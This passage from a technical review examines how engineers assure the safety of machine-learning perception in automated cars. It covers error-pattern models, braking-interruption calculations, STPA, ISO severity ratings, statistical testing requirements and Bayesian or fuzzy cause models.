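They applied these measures to three perception systems and two collections of recorded drives. Between 65 and 93 per cent of the errors fell below the critical thresholds. Many of the remaining errors were probably harmless too, because the calculation includes any object that the car could physically reach and ignores lanes. In one collection, about 90 per cent of the missed cars that counted as critical were outside the car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues recommend the scores for finding cases to examine more closely, not for safety certification.

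The scores can also be too low. In one recording, a perception system missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, but the braking demand peaked at a moderate 2.4 m/s² because the recorded car slowed and stopped as the other vehicle did. A car that relied on this perception system might not have slowed, and the braking it needed would then have kept rising. To find out, an engineer has to model how the car would behave while its perception system misses the vehicle.

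### Error sequences and patterns

*STEAM & MoSAFE*, by Krzysztof Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo and Hiroshi Kuwajima of the car supplier DENSO, adds time to the causal chain of ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). STEAM stands for the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model.

In this model, a hazardous error sequence is a particular series of errors in one component that results from a functional insufficiency and leads to hazardous behaviour of the car. The detector's 60 omissions of the trailer are an example. A hazardous error pattern describes a whole class of such sequences, such as "the detector omits a vehicle in the lane from more than 50 images in a row". A hazardous behaviour pattern describes a class of behaviours of the car, by specifying how far the car must deviate from its intended behaviour, and for how long, to be dangerous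 in a given situation. There are usually several error sequences between the detector and the car's behaviour, because a run of wrong detections causes a run of wrong tracker outputs, which causes a run of wrong plans.

The idea developed from *The missing link* (2021), by Czarnecki, Kuwajima and others. That work paired a driving situation, such as a car turning in front of an oncoming vehicle, with all the sequences of perception mistakes that would cause a crash in it. STEAM extends the approach from perception to errors in any component.

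STEAM also sorts the conditions of a driving scenario by whether they influence the car's inputs and whether they influence the step from hazardous behaviour to harm. The table gives examples for a car that fails to brake.

| | Influences the car's inputs | Does not influence the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Influences whether harm follows | a vehicle is standing in the lane | the road has little grip |
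| Does not influence whether harm follows | the colour of that vehicle | anything else, which the analyst can ignore |

This sorting lets analysts judge how dangerous it is not to brake using only the conditions in the upper row, without considering the vehicle's colour or the detector's design. They add the colour later, when they look for possible causes of the error. Triggering conditions are only some of the conditions that influence the inputs, since the colour may have nothing to do with a particular miss.

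### How long can the brakes be off?

MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors) is Czarnecki and Kuwajima's method for finding the patterns. The analyst starts with the behaviour of the whole car and works backwards to the components.

Their main example is a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). It plans to brake gently, at 1 m/s², and to stop 5 metres behind the vehicle. It needs 15²/(2 × 1) = 112.5 metres for this, so it starts to brake at a distance of 117.5 metres and comes to rest after 15 seconds. The model divides this time into 150 steps of a tenth of a second. The planner continually recalculates the braking it needs from the speed v and the remaining distance d:

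required braking = v² / (2 × (d − 5))

If the car loses time, the required braking rises above 1 m/s² and the planner brakes harder, up to a maximum of 8 m/s².

The hazardous behaviour is an interruption of braking. As a worst case, Czarnecki and Kuwajima assume that the car accelerates at 1 m/s² during the interruption, unless it is already travelling at 15 m/s. They find that interruptions totalling less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a crash. They do not show the derivation, but the figure follows from the numbers above.

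Suppose the approach has gone to plan until the car's speed is u, and the brakes then release for T seconds. At that moment the car is u²/2 + 5 metres from the vehicle. During the interruption it travels uT + T²/2 metres and reaches a speed of u + T. It then needs another (u + T)²/16 metres to stop at 8 m/s². It just touches the vehicle if:

uT + T²/2 + (u + T)²/16 = u²/2 + 5

The smallest T that satisfies this equation is 1.97 seconds. It occurs at the most sensitive moment, late in the approach, when the car is 8.2 metres from the vehicle and moving at about 2.5 metres per second. At the start, the car could go 6.9 seconds without braking and still stop in time.

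A car may also lose its brakes several times during one approach. Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem, whose proof they leave out, that a single interruption can always replace several shorter ones and cause a faster impact. In one of their examples, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 metres per second, as does a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment. The limit of 1.97 seconds therefore applies to the total length of the interruptions, however many there are. This means that fewer than 19 time steps without braking out of 150 are harmless.

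Longer interruptions can cause faster impacts. The next table gives the total interruption that could lead to each severity class of ISO 26262.

| Severity class | Expected injuries | Impact speed (m/s) | Total interruption (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | none | up to 5.3 | 1.97 to 2.29 |
| S1 | light to moderate | 5.3 to 7.8 | 2.29 to 2.76 |
| S2 | severe, survival probable | 7.8 to 10.3 | 2.76 to 3.57 |
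| S3 | life-threatening, survival uncertain | 10.3 to 15 | 3.57 to 7.83 |

The speed limits come from injury statistics for people wearing seat belts in the front of the approaching car. Injury risk in those statistics depends on how abruptly the car's speed changes in the crash, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima cautiously assume that the car loses its entire impact speed. It would lose only about half in a crash with a vehicle of equal mass, but nearly all in a crash with a heavy lorry, so the assumption adds little safety margin in the trailer example.

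The boundary between S2 and S3 looks slightly too high. If the interruption begins at 6.93 metres per second, the car is 29 metres from the vehicle. Accelerating at 1 m/s², it covers that distance in 3.37 seconds and hits the vehicle at 10.3 metres per second. An interruption 0.2 seconds shorter than the published boundary can therefore reach S3. The other boundaries agree with the model's equations.

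The pattern "at least 19 of 150 steps without braking" is an over-approximation because it includes every interruption that causes a crash in this scenario, but also many that do not. If the car doesn't brake for the first 40 steps, for example, it still has 57.5 metres left and needs to brake at only 2.1 m/s² to stop where it planned. The approximation requires only a count, whereas an exact description would have to state when each interruption occurs and how the interruptions combine. But treating harmless sequences as dangerous can make the requirements on the detector stricter than necessary.

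Weak braking is much less dangerous than interrupted braking in this example. If the car always brakes 14 per cent less than required, the repeated recalculation makes up nearly all of the difference, and the car overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres. Even with half the required braking, it overshoots by less than 2 metres and stays clear of the vehicle.

### From the brakes back to the detector

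Czarnecki and Kuwajima next look for the errors inside the car that could keep the brakes off for 19 steps. They use weakest preconditions, a tool computer scientists developed to prove programs correct. The weakest precondition for a result is the broadest condition on a program's input that guarantees the result. Here the result is the dangerous behaviour, so the weakest precondition covers every sequence of input errors that produces it.

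The planner comes first because it is closest to the brakes. If the tracker reports no vehicle within range, the planner calculates that the road is clear and doesn't brake, so each step in which the tracker's list omits the vehicle causes one step without braking. The precondition is therefore the same pattern in the tracker's output, with the vehicle missing in at least 19 of 150 steps.

The tracker is harder to analyse because it keeps an object on its list for a while after the last detection. A short gap in the detections has no effect on the planner, but a long one does. The exact precondition would have to describe every arrangement of gaps that defeats this memory. Czarnecki and Kuwajima avoid the problem by observing that the tracker can hide missed detections but never adds any. If the tracker omits the vehicle 19 times, the detector must have missed it at least 19 times. It follows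 that:

P(at least 19 steps without braking) ≤ P(at least 19 missed detections)

Fewer than 19 missed detections in 150 steps therefore cannot cause a crash along this path, but 19 or more do not always cause one. With a tracker that bridges nine missed detections in a row, the detector could miss the vehicle in every second image, 75 times in all, and the car would still brake normally.

The result is a fault tree whose events are patterns over time, such as "at least 19 of 150", instead of single failures. One kind of arrow marks a cause, and another marks a logical implication from an over-approximation. A reader can so tell where the tree describes what happens in the car and where it only gives a safe limit.

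The backward analysis ends at the detector, because nobody can calculate which images will make a neural network miss a vehicle 19 times. Instead, the team sets a limit on how often this pattern of misses may occur and tests the detector to estimate how often it does. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that this can be done without knowing the triggering conditions, which may be impossible to identify. An assurance model can then connect the detector to the hazard even if the cause of the detector's errors is unknown.

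This works only if people can interpret what passes between the components. In some newer driving systems, neural networks exchange long lists of numbers that have no defined meaning. Czarnecki and Kuwajima concede that their method doesn't apply to systems made up mainly of such networks, because an engineer can't state what a missing vehicle would look like in those numbers.

### A check in a simulator

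Czarnecki and Kuwajima compared their predictions with the behaviour of a complete driving system in a detailed simulator. The system had a laser scanner with a neural-network detector, a tracker, a planner and software to control speed and steering. They adjusted the model's braking, acceleration and reaction times to match the system's, then deleted the stationary vehicle from the detector's output for several consecutive images.

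The adjusted model predicted that 7 missed detections would be safe. If the detector had already found the vehicle at the beginning of the approach, the tracker would make up for another 9, raising the safe number to 16. The researchers placed a gap in detections at the moment the model identified as most dangerous, and ran each gap length from 23 to 27 images 100 times. There were no collisions with a gap of 23 images, but the car crashed in 17 per cent of runs with 24 and in all of them with 27.

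The prediction was therefore conservative, mainly because the simulated car accelerated more gently during the gap than the model assumed. The 500 runs took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer. Without a model to identify the worst moment, the researchers would probably have needed far more runs to try many different arrangements of gaps.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima then base the safety argument on the simulated limit. They propose restricting how often the detector misses the vehicle in 24 or more of 56 images, which span the time this car takes to stop. This limit has weaker support than the predicted 16. No collisions in 100 runs is still compatible with a collision probability of up to about 3 per cent, and the researchers simulated only consecutive misses because scattered misses are less dangerous in the model. A team relying on 24 would need more runs with 23 consecutive misses and some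 with scattered misses.

### Accidents without a failed component

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to explaining accidents as chains of failures, because an accident can happen even when no component fails. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on systems with machine learning, gives three ways this can happen. Components can interact in ways nobody anticipated, designers can make wrong assumptions, and people can operate a system outside its specified conditions.

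The motorway car could have an accident of this kind. Suppose the detector's specification allows it to omit a vehicle from up to 50 images in a row. The planner's specification requires it to wait until ten images have shown a new object before braking, so that brief false detections don't cause needless braking. The detector omits the broken-down vehicle from the first 45 images and then reports it correctly. By the time the planner has waited for ten more images, the car has travelled 55 × 1.25 = 68.75 metres. It has 56.25 metres left but needs 62.5 metres to stop, so it hits the vehicle at about 8 metres per second, even though both components have met their specifications.

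*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examines attacks on laser scanners. When the vehicle ahead briefly disappeared from the sensor data and then reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked late, which led to collisions in some runs. A missed detection can therefore still have consequences after detection resumes.

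Leveson also distinguishes safety from reliability. *Safety* retells her example of a tank that stores flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it bursts, the pressure may be higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas in time can make even a thin-walled tank safe. For the motorway car, a better detector is like the thicker walls, and a lower speed could serve as the valve. At 20 metres per second instead of 25, the car needs only 40 metres to stop and travels 1 metre per image. It can then tolerate 85 missing images instead of 50 with the same detector.

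### Unsafe control actions

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents of this kind. Engineers in aerospace and the car industry use it widely, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026).

The analyst first lists the harm to prevent and the hazards that could lead to it, then draws a diagram of who or what controls the system. The diagram includes software, actuators, sensors and human operators, along with the commands that pass between them and the feedback that returns. Next, the analyst looks for situations in which each command, or its absence, would be unsafe. Each such case is an unsafe control action, which can take four forms, shown here for the braking command.

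| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | a vehicle is standing in the lane and the planner does not brake |
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | the planner brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | the planner starts to brake only 56 metres from the vehicle |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | the planner releases the brakes while the car is still approaching the vehicle |

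Finally, the analyst works out causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could occur, and derives constraints to prevent them. The cause may be a broken part, missing or delayed feedback, a controller's incorrect representation of the road, or two conflicting requirements. For late braking, the analyst would ask how long the planner can take to respond to a vehicle, and would find the ten-image wait. An FMEA could easily miss it, because neither a permitted omission of 45 images nor a specified wait of ten is a failure mode.

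Defenders of the causal chain can reply that these results fit into the same assurance model. An unsafe control action describes behaviour in a particular situation, and so corresponds closely to a hazard as defined earlier. The braking interruption in MoSAFE, for instance, has the form of a command that ends too soon. The conditions in a causal scenario can become events under an AND gate, even if none of them is a failure:

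late braking = detector omits the vehicle from 45 images AND planner waits for ten more

An engineer can then identify a fault as the 2004 taxonomy defines it, because the specification gave the detector the whole margin of 50 images and left none for the planner. Working backwards with MoSAFE could reveal the same problem, since a weakest precondition depends on how a component responds to its inputs, not on whether it meets its specification. If the planner's model includes the ten-image wait, the detector's limit falls from 50 missing images to 40.

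Abbaspour and colleagues name STPA and fault tree analysis as alternative ways to identify the hazard from which a team derives its safety requirements.

The reply works well for recording an accident scenario, but less well for finding one. An analyst has to notice the ten-image wait before adding it to a tree or a planner model, and is more likely to notice it in a search that starts from commands and feedback. A tree also represents feedback poorly. If a car brakes correctly for months, its driver may pay less attention and then fail to intervene when the detector does miss a vehicle. An analyst can add the event "driver inattentive", but a plain tree cannot show that the car's good record caused the inattention. It therefore makes sense to use STPA for the search, enter its scenarios in the tree and keep the control diagram with them.

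### A perception component rated as harmless

The same paper by Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm examines perception software that a safety analysis would normally set aside. The hazard analysis in ISO 26262 gives the lowest combinations of severity, frequency and difficulty of control the rating QM, for quality management, which means that ordinary quality control is enough. The paper argues that a component with this rating can still cause a safety problem, contrary to what many teams conclude. It promises case studies to show this but works through only one in detail.

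In this case, a function lets drivers take their hands off the steering wheel on motorways while they continue to supervise the car. Perception software must establish that the car is on a motorway. Suppose the car is on a similar road nearby, but the software places it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits a vehicle or an object.

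Under ISO 26262, Abbaspour and colleagues rate the severity as S2, the frequency of the situation as low and the event as normally controllable, which together give QM (quality management), meaning no safety rating. If the situation arose often enough to move up one class, the function would receive a safety rating. Under ISO 21448, frequency doesn't affect the result at this stage. Any event that can injure someone and isn't generally controllable, a stricter class than normally controllable, needs a further assessment of the remaining risk, so the same function counts as a possible source of harm.

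The QM rating also rests on the argument that the driver is responsible for switching the function on only where it is safe. This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because drivers may not know the exact conditions for safe use, and an offer from the car suggests that they hold. The software's error therefore makes the driver's error more likely, and an analyst should not treat the two as independent.

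The case contains no measurements, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is above the acceptable level. They therefore show that a QM component can contribute to a hazard, but not how often this happens. The case is still a good reason to trace the outputs of such components to the car's behaviour before leaving them out of the model.

Their example requirements for the software also show how easily a rate for single outputs can be confused with a rate for dangerous events. The software must correctly classify whether the car is inside its operational design domain at least 99 per cent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also compute its confidence at least five times a second. If each computation produces a classification, there are 180,000 in ten hours at five a second, and 99 per cent accuracy would allow 1,800 of them to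 be wrong. The limit of one in ten hours makes the 99 per cent requirement redundant, unless the limit counts something else, such as a run of wrong classifications long enough for the car to make the offer.

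## What probabilities can be put on the links?

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's analysis ends with a limit on how often the detector may miss a stationary vehicle in 19 or more of 150 time steps. To apply the limit, a team has to decide what frequency it can accept and then determine whether the detector stays below it. For a radar, the team could determine this from the failure records of many identical parts. A newly trained detector has no such records, and its misses depend on what the car encounters.

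### Setting the target

How often the pattern may occur depends on how much risk people accept from the whole car. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, list several principles that regulators apply. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and the US rule for medical devices is similar. A principle from British law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, taking into account the cost of reducing it further. For systems with learned components, Dong and colleagues favour a comparison with average human performance. In their example, an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables, the comparison would be with divers and remote operators, but they warn that the necessary records may be lacking.

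The team then divides the accepted risk among the components. Dong and colleagues start with a hazard and operability study, in which experts apply guide words such as "too late" or "wrong value" to the system's data flows. They turn the resulting chains of causes and consequences into fault trees, and try different probabilities for the basic events until the probability of the top event is acceptable. Several combinations can work, because a better tracker can make up for a worse detector. If the motorway team settles on one in a million for the detector, it may show the dangerous pattern in at most one of every million approaches to a stationary vehicle.

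### From every input to a measured rate

Burton expresses a sufficiently high probability of meeting his contract, with its assumptions A and guarantees G, as an acceptance condition:

(sum of P(i) where A(i) and G(i, M(i)) both hold) / (sum of P(i) where A(i) holds) ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability of meeting input i in use, and these probabilities make up the operational profile. AC, the acceptance criterion, is the smallest acceptable share of inputs on which the guarantees hold. If one approach counts as one input, the motorway team's AC is 0.999999.

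The weights can greatly change the result. Suppose 98 per cent of approaches are to ordinary vehicles, where the detector breaks its guarantee once in 10,000 approaches, and 2 per cent are to flatbed trailers, where it does so once in 100. The overall failure rate is 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.01, or about 0.0003, and two thirds of it comes from the trailers. A test with equal numbers of both would give 0.005, which is 17 times too high. A test on a road closed to lorries would give 0.0001, a third of the correct figure.

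On open roads nobody knows the operational profile exactly, and Burton doubts that anybody ever will. The team therefore counts failures among the inputs it has tested:

λ = (tested inputs where A holds and G fails) / (tested inputs where A holds)

It then checks that 1 − λ is greater than AC. This count weights every tested input equally, so it can substitute for the first condition only if each kind of input appears in the test about as often as it does on the road.

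Moving from the measured rate to the acceptance condition is an inductive step, from approaches that somebody tested to approaches that nobody has. The step would be small if failures were spread evenly over the inputs, but Burton points out that a triggering condition can concentrate them in one part of the domain. He therefore wants test inputs that represent the domain and also include rare and extreme cases that are good at exposing failures. These aims conflict, because a thousand extra images of trailers help the team find a weakness but also raise the measured rate. The team therefore has to reweight the results or measure the rate on a separate, representative test set.

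Burton concludes that measuring the failure rate will usually not be enough for an assurance case. He also wants evidence about the model's insufficiencies and how well the post-processing catches its errors.

### Three million approaches

Suppose the detector fails in any one approach with probability p, independently of all the others. The probability of n approaches without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

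(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. To support a claim of one in a million, the team needs about three million approaches without a failure. With one failure, it needs about 4.7 million approaches in total, and with two, about 6.3 million.

A detector that only just meets the target would probably not pass. If its true failure probability is exactly one in a million, it has a 5 per cent chance of completing three million approaches without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, its failure probability would have to be about 28 times lower.

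If a car meets a stationary vehicle in its lane once every 10,000 kilometres, three million approaches take 30 billion kilometres of driving. A simulator is faster. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's runs averaged 54 seconds on one desktop computer, so three million would take a little over five years on that machine, or 19 days on a hundred. That is feasible, but the result applies to the road only if the simulated images make the detector fail as often as real ones do. Checking this to within one in a million would again require three million real approaches.

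Adding a second sensor can reduce the testing needed, but only if the team assumes that the two sensors fail independently. If the camera's detector and a radar each miss the vehicle in one of 1,000 approaches, and do so independently, both miss it in one of a million. About 3,000 failure-free approaches for each sensor would support the two one-in-1,000 claims. To confirm by testing alone that both sensors fail together only once in a million approaches, the team would still need about three million approaches without a joint failure.

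### After retraining

Three million approaches are evidence about only one set of weights. If the detector misses a trailer and the developers retrain it with more images of trailers, the car has a different detector, and strictly speaking the count restarts at zero. With ordinary software, an engineer can often show that a small correction leaves most of the program unchanged, and so can still rely on the earlier test results. Retraining can change the detector's response to any image, including images of vehicles that the old detector always found.

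Dong and colleagues expect a component to need several rounds of testing, retraining and reassessment before it reaches its target. If each round needed three million new approaches, few teams could manage more than one. The team can instead record the images from the first round and run the new detector on them without more driving. This works for counting misses as long as the developers haven't trained on the recordings. But they will want to train on the images of the missed trailer, and once they do, detecting that trailer in the recording is no longer evidence that the detector will find the next one.

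Reusing the same recordings causes a subtler problem. Suppose the developers produce 20 retrained detectors, each with a true failure probability of one in a million, and test them all on the same three million approaches. Each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so on average one of the 20 will pass by luck. If the developers release that one and report only its result, the 95 per cent bound is no longer valid. Developers usually address this by keeping some recordings for a single final test and collecting new ones for the next release.

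Statistical methods can also apply earlier knowledge, such as the previous detector's record, to a new version. Dong and colleagues note that this prior knowledge is hard to obtain for learned components. Someone would have to judge how closely a network resembles its predecessor in the ways that matter for safety, and similar average accuracy does not establish that.

### Adding up small regions

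Dong and colleagues try to get more information out of each labelled example. Their reliability assessment model estimates the probability that a classifier will misclassify the next random input. It divides the range of possible inputs into m small cells and adds up:

λ = Op₁ × λ₁ + Op₂ × λ₂ + … + Opₘ × λₘ

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong.

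Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which every input is a point in a square with sides of length 1 and has one of two labels. Each cell has to be small enough that a single label is correct throughout it. They chose sides of 0.004 based on the distance between points with different labels, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

The method estimates how often each cell will be used by placing a smooth bump over every recorded point, adding up the bumps, and multiplying the height of the sum at the cell's centre by the cell's area. It estimates the error rate by drawing random points in the cell and counting how many the classifier gets wrong, which requires a correct label for the cell. If the recorded points in the cell all have the same label, the method uses that one. If their labels differ, it cautiously counts the whole cell as wrong. If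 the cell has no recorded points, it uses the label that the classifier gives to most of the random points.

The rule for empty cells is the weakest part of the method. If a classifier gets a whole cell wrong, its wrong answer wins the vote there, and the cell's estimated error rate is zero. A detector that always misses flatbed trailers could therefore look perfect in a region without any labelled trailers. Dong and colleagues concede that the rule relies on a strong assumption, and suggest having people label more examples where such regions may exist.

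Images need a different procedure because they produce too many cells. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 brightness values, and splitting each into two ranges gives about 10²³⁶ cells. Dong and colleagues first compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers and estimate the operational profile from those. They then test random variations of a sample of images and compute an average weighted by the profile. The table shows results for three artificial data sets and two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of colour photographs of ten kinds of object.

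| Data and training | Test error | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Artificial, sparse | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Artificial, dense | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Digits, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.05% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.02% |
| Photographs, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Photographs, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

In the Siemens challenge, weighting the cells by the operational profile raised the average from 0.30 to 0.49 per cent, because many inputs fell near the boundary between the two labels, where the classifier made most of its mistakes.

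The comparison with the test errors is less reassuring. If test points come from the same distribution as inputs in use, the classifier's test error rate is a direct estimate of the same probability. This rate is higher than the model's estimate for all three artificial data sets, and nearly ten times higher for the sparse one. Dong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that these classifiers resist small disturbances well. The vote in empty cells could also explain it, since the gap is widest where data are scarce.

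The stated uncertainty is also surprisingly small. For the Siemens challenge, the 97.5 per cent upper bound is 0.4899 per cent, barely above the estimate of 0.4891 per cent. The paper's formula gives this bound only if the figure the paper labels a variance is actually a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound is about 0.88 per cent.

For the photographs, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated failure probability by more than two thirds, so the two measures rank the classifiers in opposite order. The estimate includes copies of each image in which every pixel may change slightly and at random, and the classifier with ordinary training often fails on those. Whether this matters on the road depends on the images a real camera produces. Low sun, for example, brightens a whole region of the picture rather than changing separate pixels at random.

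Dong and colleagues also applied the method to two robots. Adversarial training raised the estimated reliability of a simulated underwater vehicle that has to recognise six kinds of object. For a real ground robot that recognises five traffic signs, it reduced the average precision on test images from 99 to 80 per cent, and the robot's estimated reliability also fell. Neither estimate was compared with failures counted on later missions. The best independent check used a hospital tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. The tool has only 11 inputs, and the method's result agreed with a direct count over 100,000 random samples, which supports the calculation but not the choice of operational profile.

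The method rests on seven assumptions. The right-hand column gives examples of how each could fail for a detector on a motorway.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different correct labels are clearly separated, by a distance the data reveal | in thick fog, a lane with a trailer in it looks like an empty one |
| The data set represents use | developers collect extra images of rare vehicles |
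| All inputs in a cell have the same correct label | the distance estimated from the data was too large |
| The classifier beats random guessing in every cell | the detector misses every flatbed trailer in low sun |
| All inputs in a cell are equally likely | changes in light affect many pixels together |
| The estimates for different cells are independent | one weakness affects thousands of cells |
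| Uncertainty comes mainly from which cells were sampled | the estimated profile is wrong for a new route |

The second assumption is probably the easiest to fix. Cars can record what they encounter on the road, and the team can estimate the operational profile from these recordings without labelling the images. The fourth assumption is harder because checking it requires examples from the regions where the team has none.

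### When misses come together

Dong and colleagues treat successive inputs as independent. They count only the image in which an object first appears, because neighbouring video images aren't independent, and leave tracking the object over later images to future work. For the motorway car, the danger lies in those later images, because one early miss is harmless but 19 misses may not be.

Suppose the detector misses a stationary vehicle in 5 per cent of all time steps, or 7.5 of the 150 steps in an average approach. If every miss is independent of the others, the number of misses in an approach follows a binomial distribution:

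P(at least 19 misses) = Σ C(150, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 19 to 150

C(150, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of 150. The sum is 0.00019, or about 2 in 10,000 approaches. If the detector instead always misses some vehicles and never misses the others, the same 5 per cent means that 1 approach in 20 reaches the limit, which is 260 times as many. The table adds other patterns with the same average.

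| How the misses fall | Approaches with at least 19 misses |
|---|---|
| 7 or 8 in every approach | none |
| Independently in each step | 0.02% |
| All 150 steps in some approaches, none in the others | 5% |
| Independently, but at 23% for one vehicle in ten and 3% for the rest | 10% |
| In blocks of ten steps, with each block missed at 5% | 17% |
| Exactly 19 in some approaches, none in the others | 39% |

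The last row is the highest possible value, since an average of 7.5 misses allows at most 7.5/19 of the approaches to contain 19. A per-step rate of 5 per cent is therefore compatible with anything from no dangerous approaches to 39 in 100. (The figures count approaches that reach the limit, not collisions.)

The row with 23 and 3 per cent is perhaps the most realistic. Its misses are independent for any one vehicle, so an engineer who studied a single approach would see no sign of dependence. The dependence arises because some vehicles are easy to detect throughout the approach and others are hard. A flatbed trailer could be one of the hard ones.

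The remedy is to count approaches instead of time steps. Under Burton's contract, the team can write G as "fewer than 19 misses in 150 steps" and treat the whole approach as one input, so the dependence between misses within an approach no longer matters.

Whole approaches can still depend on one another. Suppose the team records 3,000 approaches, but they involve only 30 different vehicles, each filmed by 100 passing cars. If the detector either finds a given vehicle every time or misses it every time, the test contains only 30 independent trials. With no failures, the upper bound is then about 10 per cent, whereas 3,000 independent trials would support a bound of 0.1 per cent. Weather, routes and camera models can link approaches in the same way. Even three million approaches recorded during one dry summer would be weak evidence about how the detector performs in other weather.

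### Causes that only raise the odds

A causal model needs probabilities for the links that lead to a detector failure, as well as for the failure itself. The gates of a fault tree suit these links poorly. An AND gate represents causes that always produce their effect when they occur together, whereas low sun only sometimes blinds a camera, which makes a miss more likely.

A Bayesian network can express this. Each node is a variable, such as the position of the sun, and an arrow leads from each cause to its effect. Every node has a table with its probabilities for each combination of its direct causes. Take the car with two cameras again. Suppose the sun is low 2 per cent of the time, each detector then misses the vehicle with a probability of 0.5, and otherwise with a probability of 0.001. Given the position of the sun, the two detectors fail independently. The probability that both miss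 the vehicle is:

0.02 × 0.5² + 0.98 × 0.001² ≈ 0.005

Each detector alone misses the vehicle with a probability of about 0.011. Multiplying the two probabilities would give 0.00012, which is about 40 times too low.

Experts can choose the links in a model while the probabilities are estimated from data. In *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, Adee (2023) built a network for a test car with four laser scanners and a neural network that detects other cars. Experts drew the arrows. They judged that weather affects the road surface and the light, that both of these affect reflections, and that reflections can cause missed cars. They also judged that cars can be missed when other objects hide them or when they are at the edge of the sensor's field of view. Adee estimated the probabilities from labelled recordings, mostly of motorways,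 separately for each area of 20 by 10 metres around the test car.

Estimating the probability of a miss for each combination of direct causes in each area requires a lot of data. Four degrees of concealment, reflections or none, and a car fully or partly in view give 16 combinations, which makes 2,240 probabilities across 140 areas. Some combinations never occurred in some areas, and cars partly out of view were so rare that Adee drew no conclusion about them.

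The experts had also left out a cause. To look for such gaps, Adee estimated the probabilities from 80 per cent of the data and searched the remaining scenes for results to which the network gave a very low probability. Experts examined these scenes and attributed about half of those selected for missed cars to chance. For the rest, they suggested possible causes, including dense traffic, cars loaded on a trailer and mistakes in the labels. When Adee added traffic density as a cause of missed cars, the number of surprising scenes fell by 25 per cent. Adding whether the other vehicle was moving or parked increased the number by 29 per cent, so the experts rejected that as a cause. The method can show that something is missing, but people still have to guess what it is.

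Traffic density turned out to affect both how often cars were hidden and how often the detector missed them. This distorts a simple count, much as the flatbed trailers did in the earlier example with fog. A causal network can correct for it:

P(miss if hidden) = Σ P(miss, given hidden and traffic level z) × P(z)

The formula applies the ordinary mix of traffic to hidden cars, which appear mostly in dense traffic in the recordings. In one area, 40 to 60 metres along the car's axis and 30 to 40 metres to the side, the probability of missing a largely hidden car was 0.79 by simple counting and 0.95 after the correction. Adee argues that if the limit were 0.8, a team relying on the simple count would have wrongly accepted the system.

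The right figure depends on the purpose of the limit. If the limit restricts how often the detector misses hidden cars in everyday use, and traffic stays as it was in the recordings, 0.79 is correct. The corrected 0.95 is the better estimate of what hiding a car does by itself, which matters if the team wants to know how much it would gain from a sensor with a clearer view, or if the detector will be used on roads with different traffic. But the correction works only if traffic density is the only important common cause and the data contain enough hidden cars at every traffic level.

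### Numbers from experts

Where recordings are lacking, experts supply the probabilities, and a single number can hide how little they know. Adee describes an extension called an evidential network, in which experts can leave part of the probability undecided. In one example, they assign 40 per cent to "car detected", 11.6 per cent to "not detected", and 16.8 per cent to either of the two without saying which. Another 20 per cent covers both of these and any outcomes nobody has listed, and the remaining 11.6 per cent covers only unlisted outcomes. The probability of detection is therefore at least 40 per cent and at most 40 + 16.8 + 20 = 76.8 per cent. A range this wide gives the team a reason to collect data before relying on this link.

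A fuzzy cause tree deals with vague estimates in another way. It has the structure of a fault tree, but each event carries a range with a most plausible value in place of a single probability. Experts usually describe the event in words, and a table translates the words into numbers. "Unlikely" might become the triple 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and "fairly likely" 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. If low sun is unlikely, and a miss in low sun is fairly likely, an AND gate multiplies the lowest, middle and highest values separately:

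(0.01 × 0.1, 0.02 × 0.3, 0.05 × 0.5) = (0.001, 0.006, 0.025)

The highest value is 25 times the lowest, after only one gate. Many analysts then reduce the result to a single figure, such as the average of the three values, which is about 0.011. This makes causes easier to rank, but it discards the spread between the values, which is the information they chose the method to capture.

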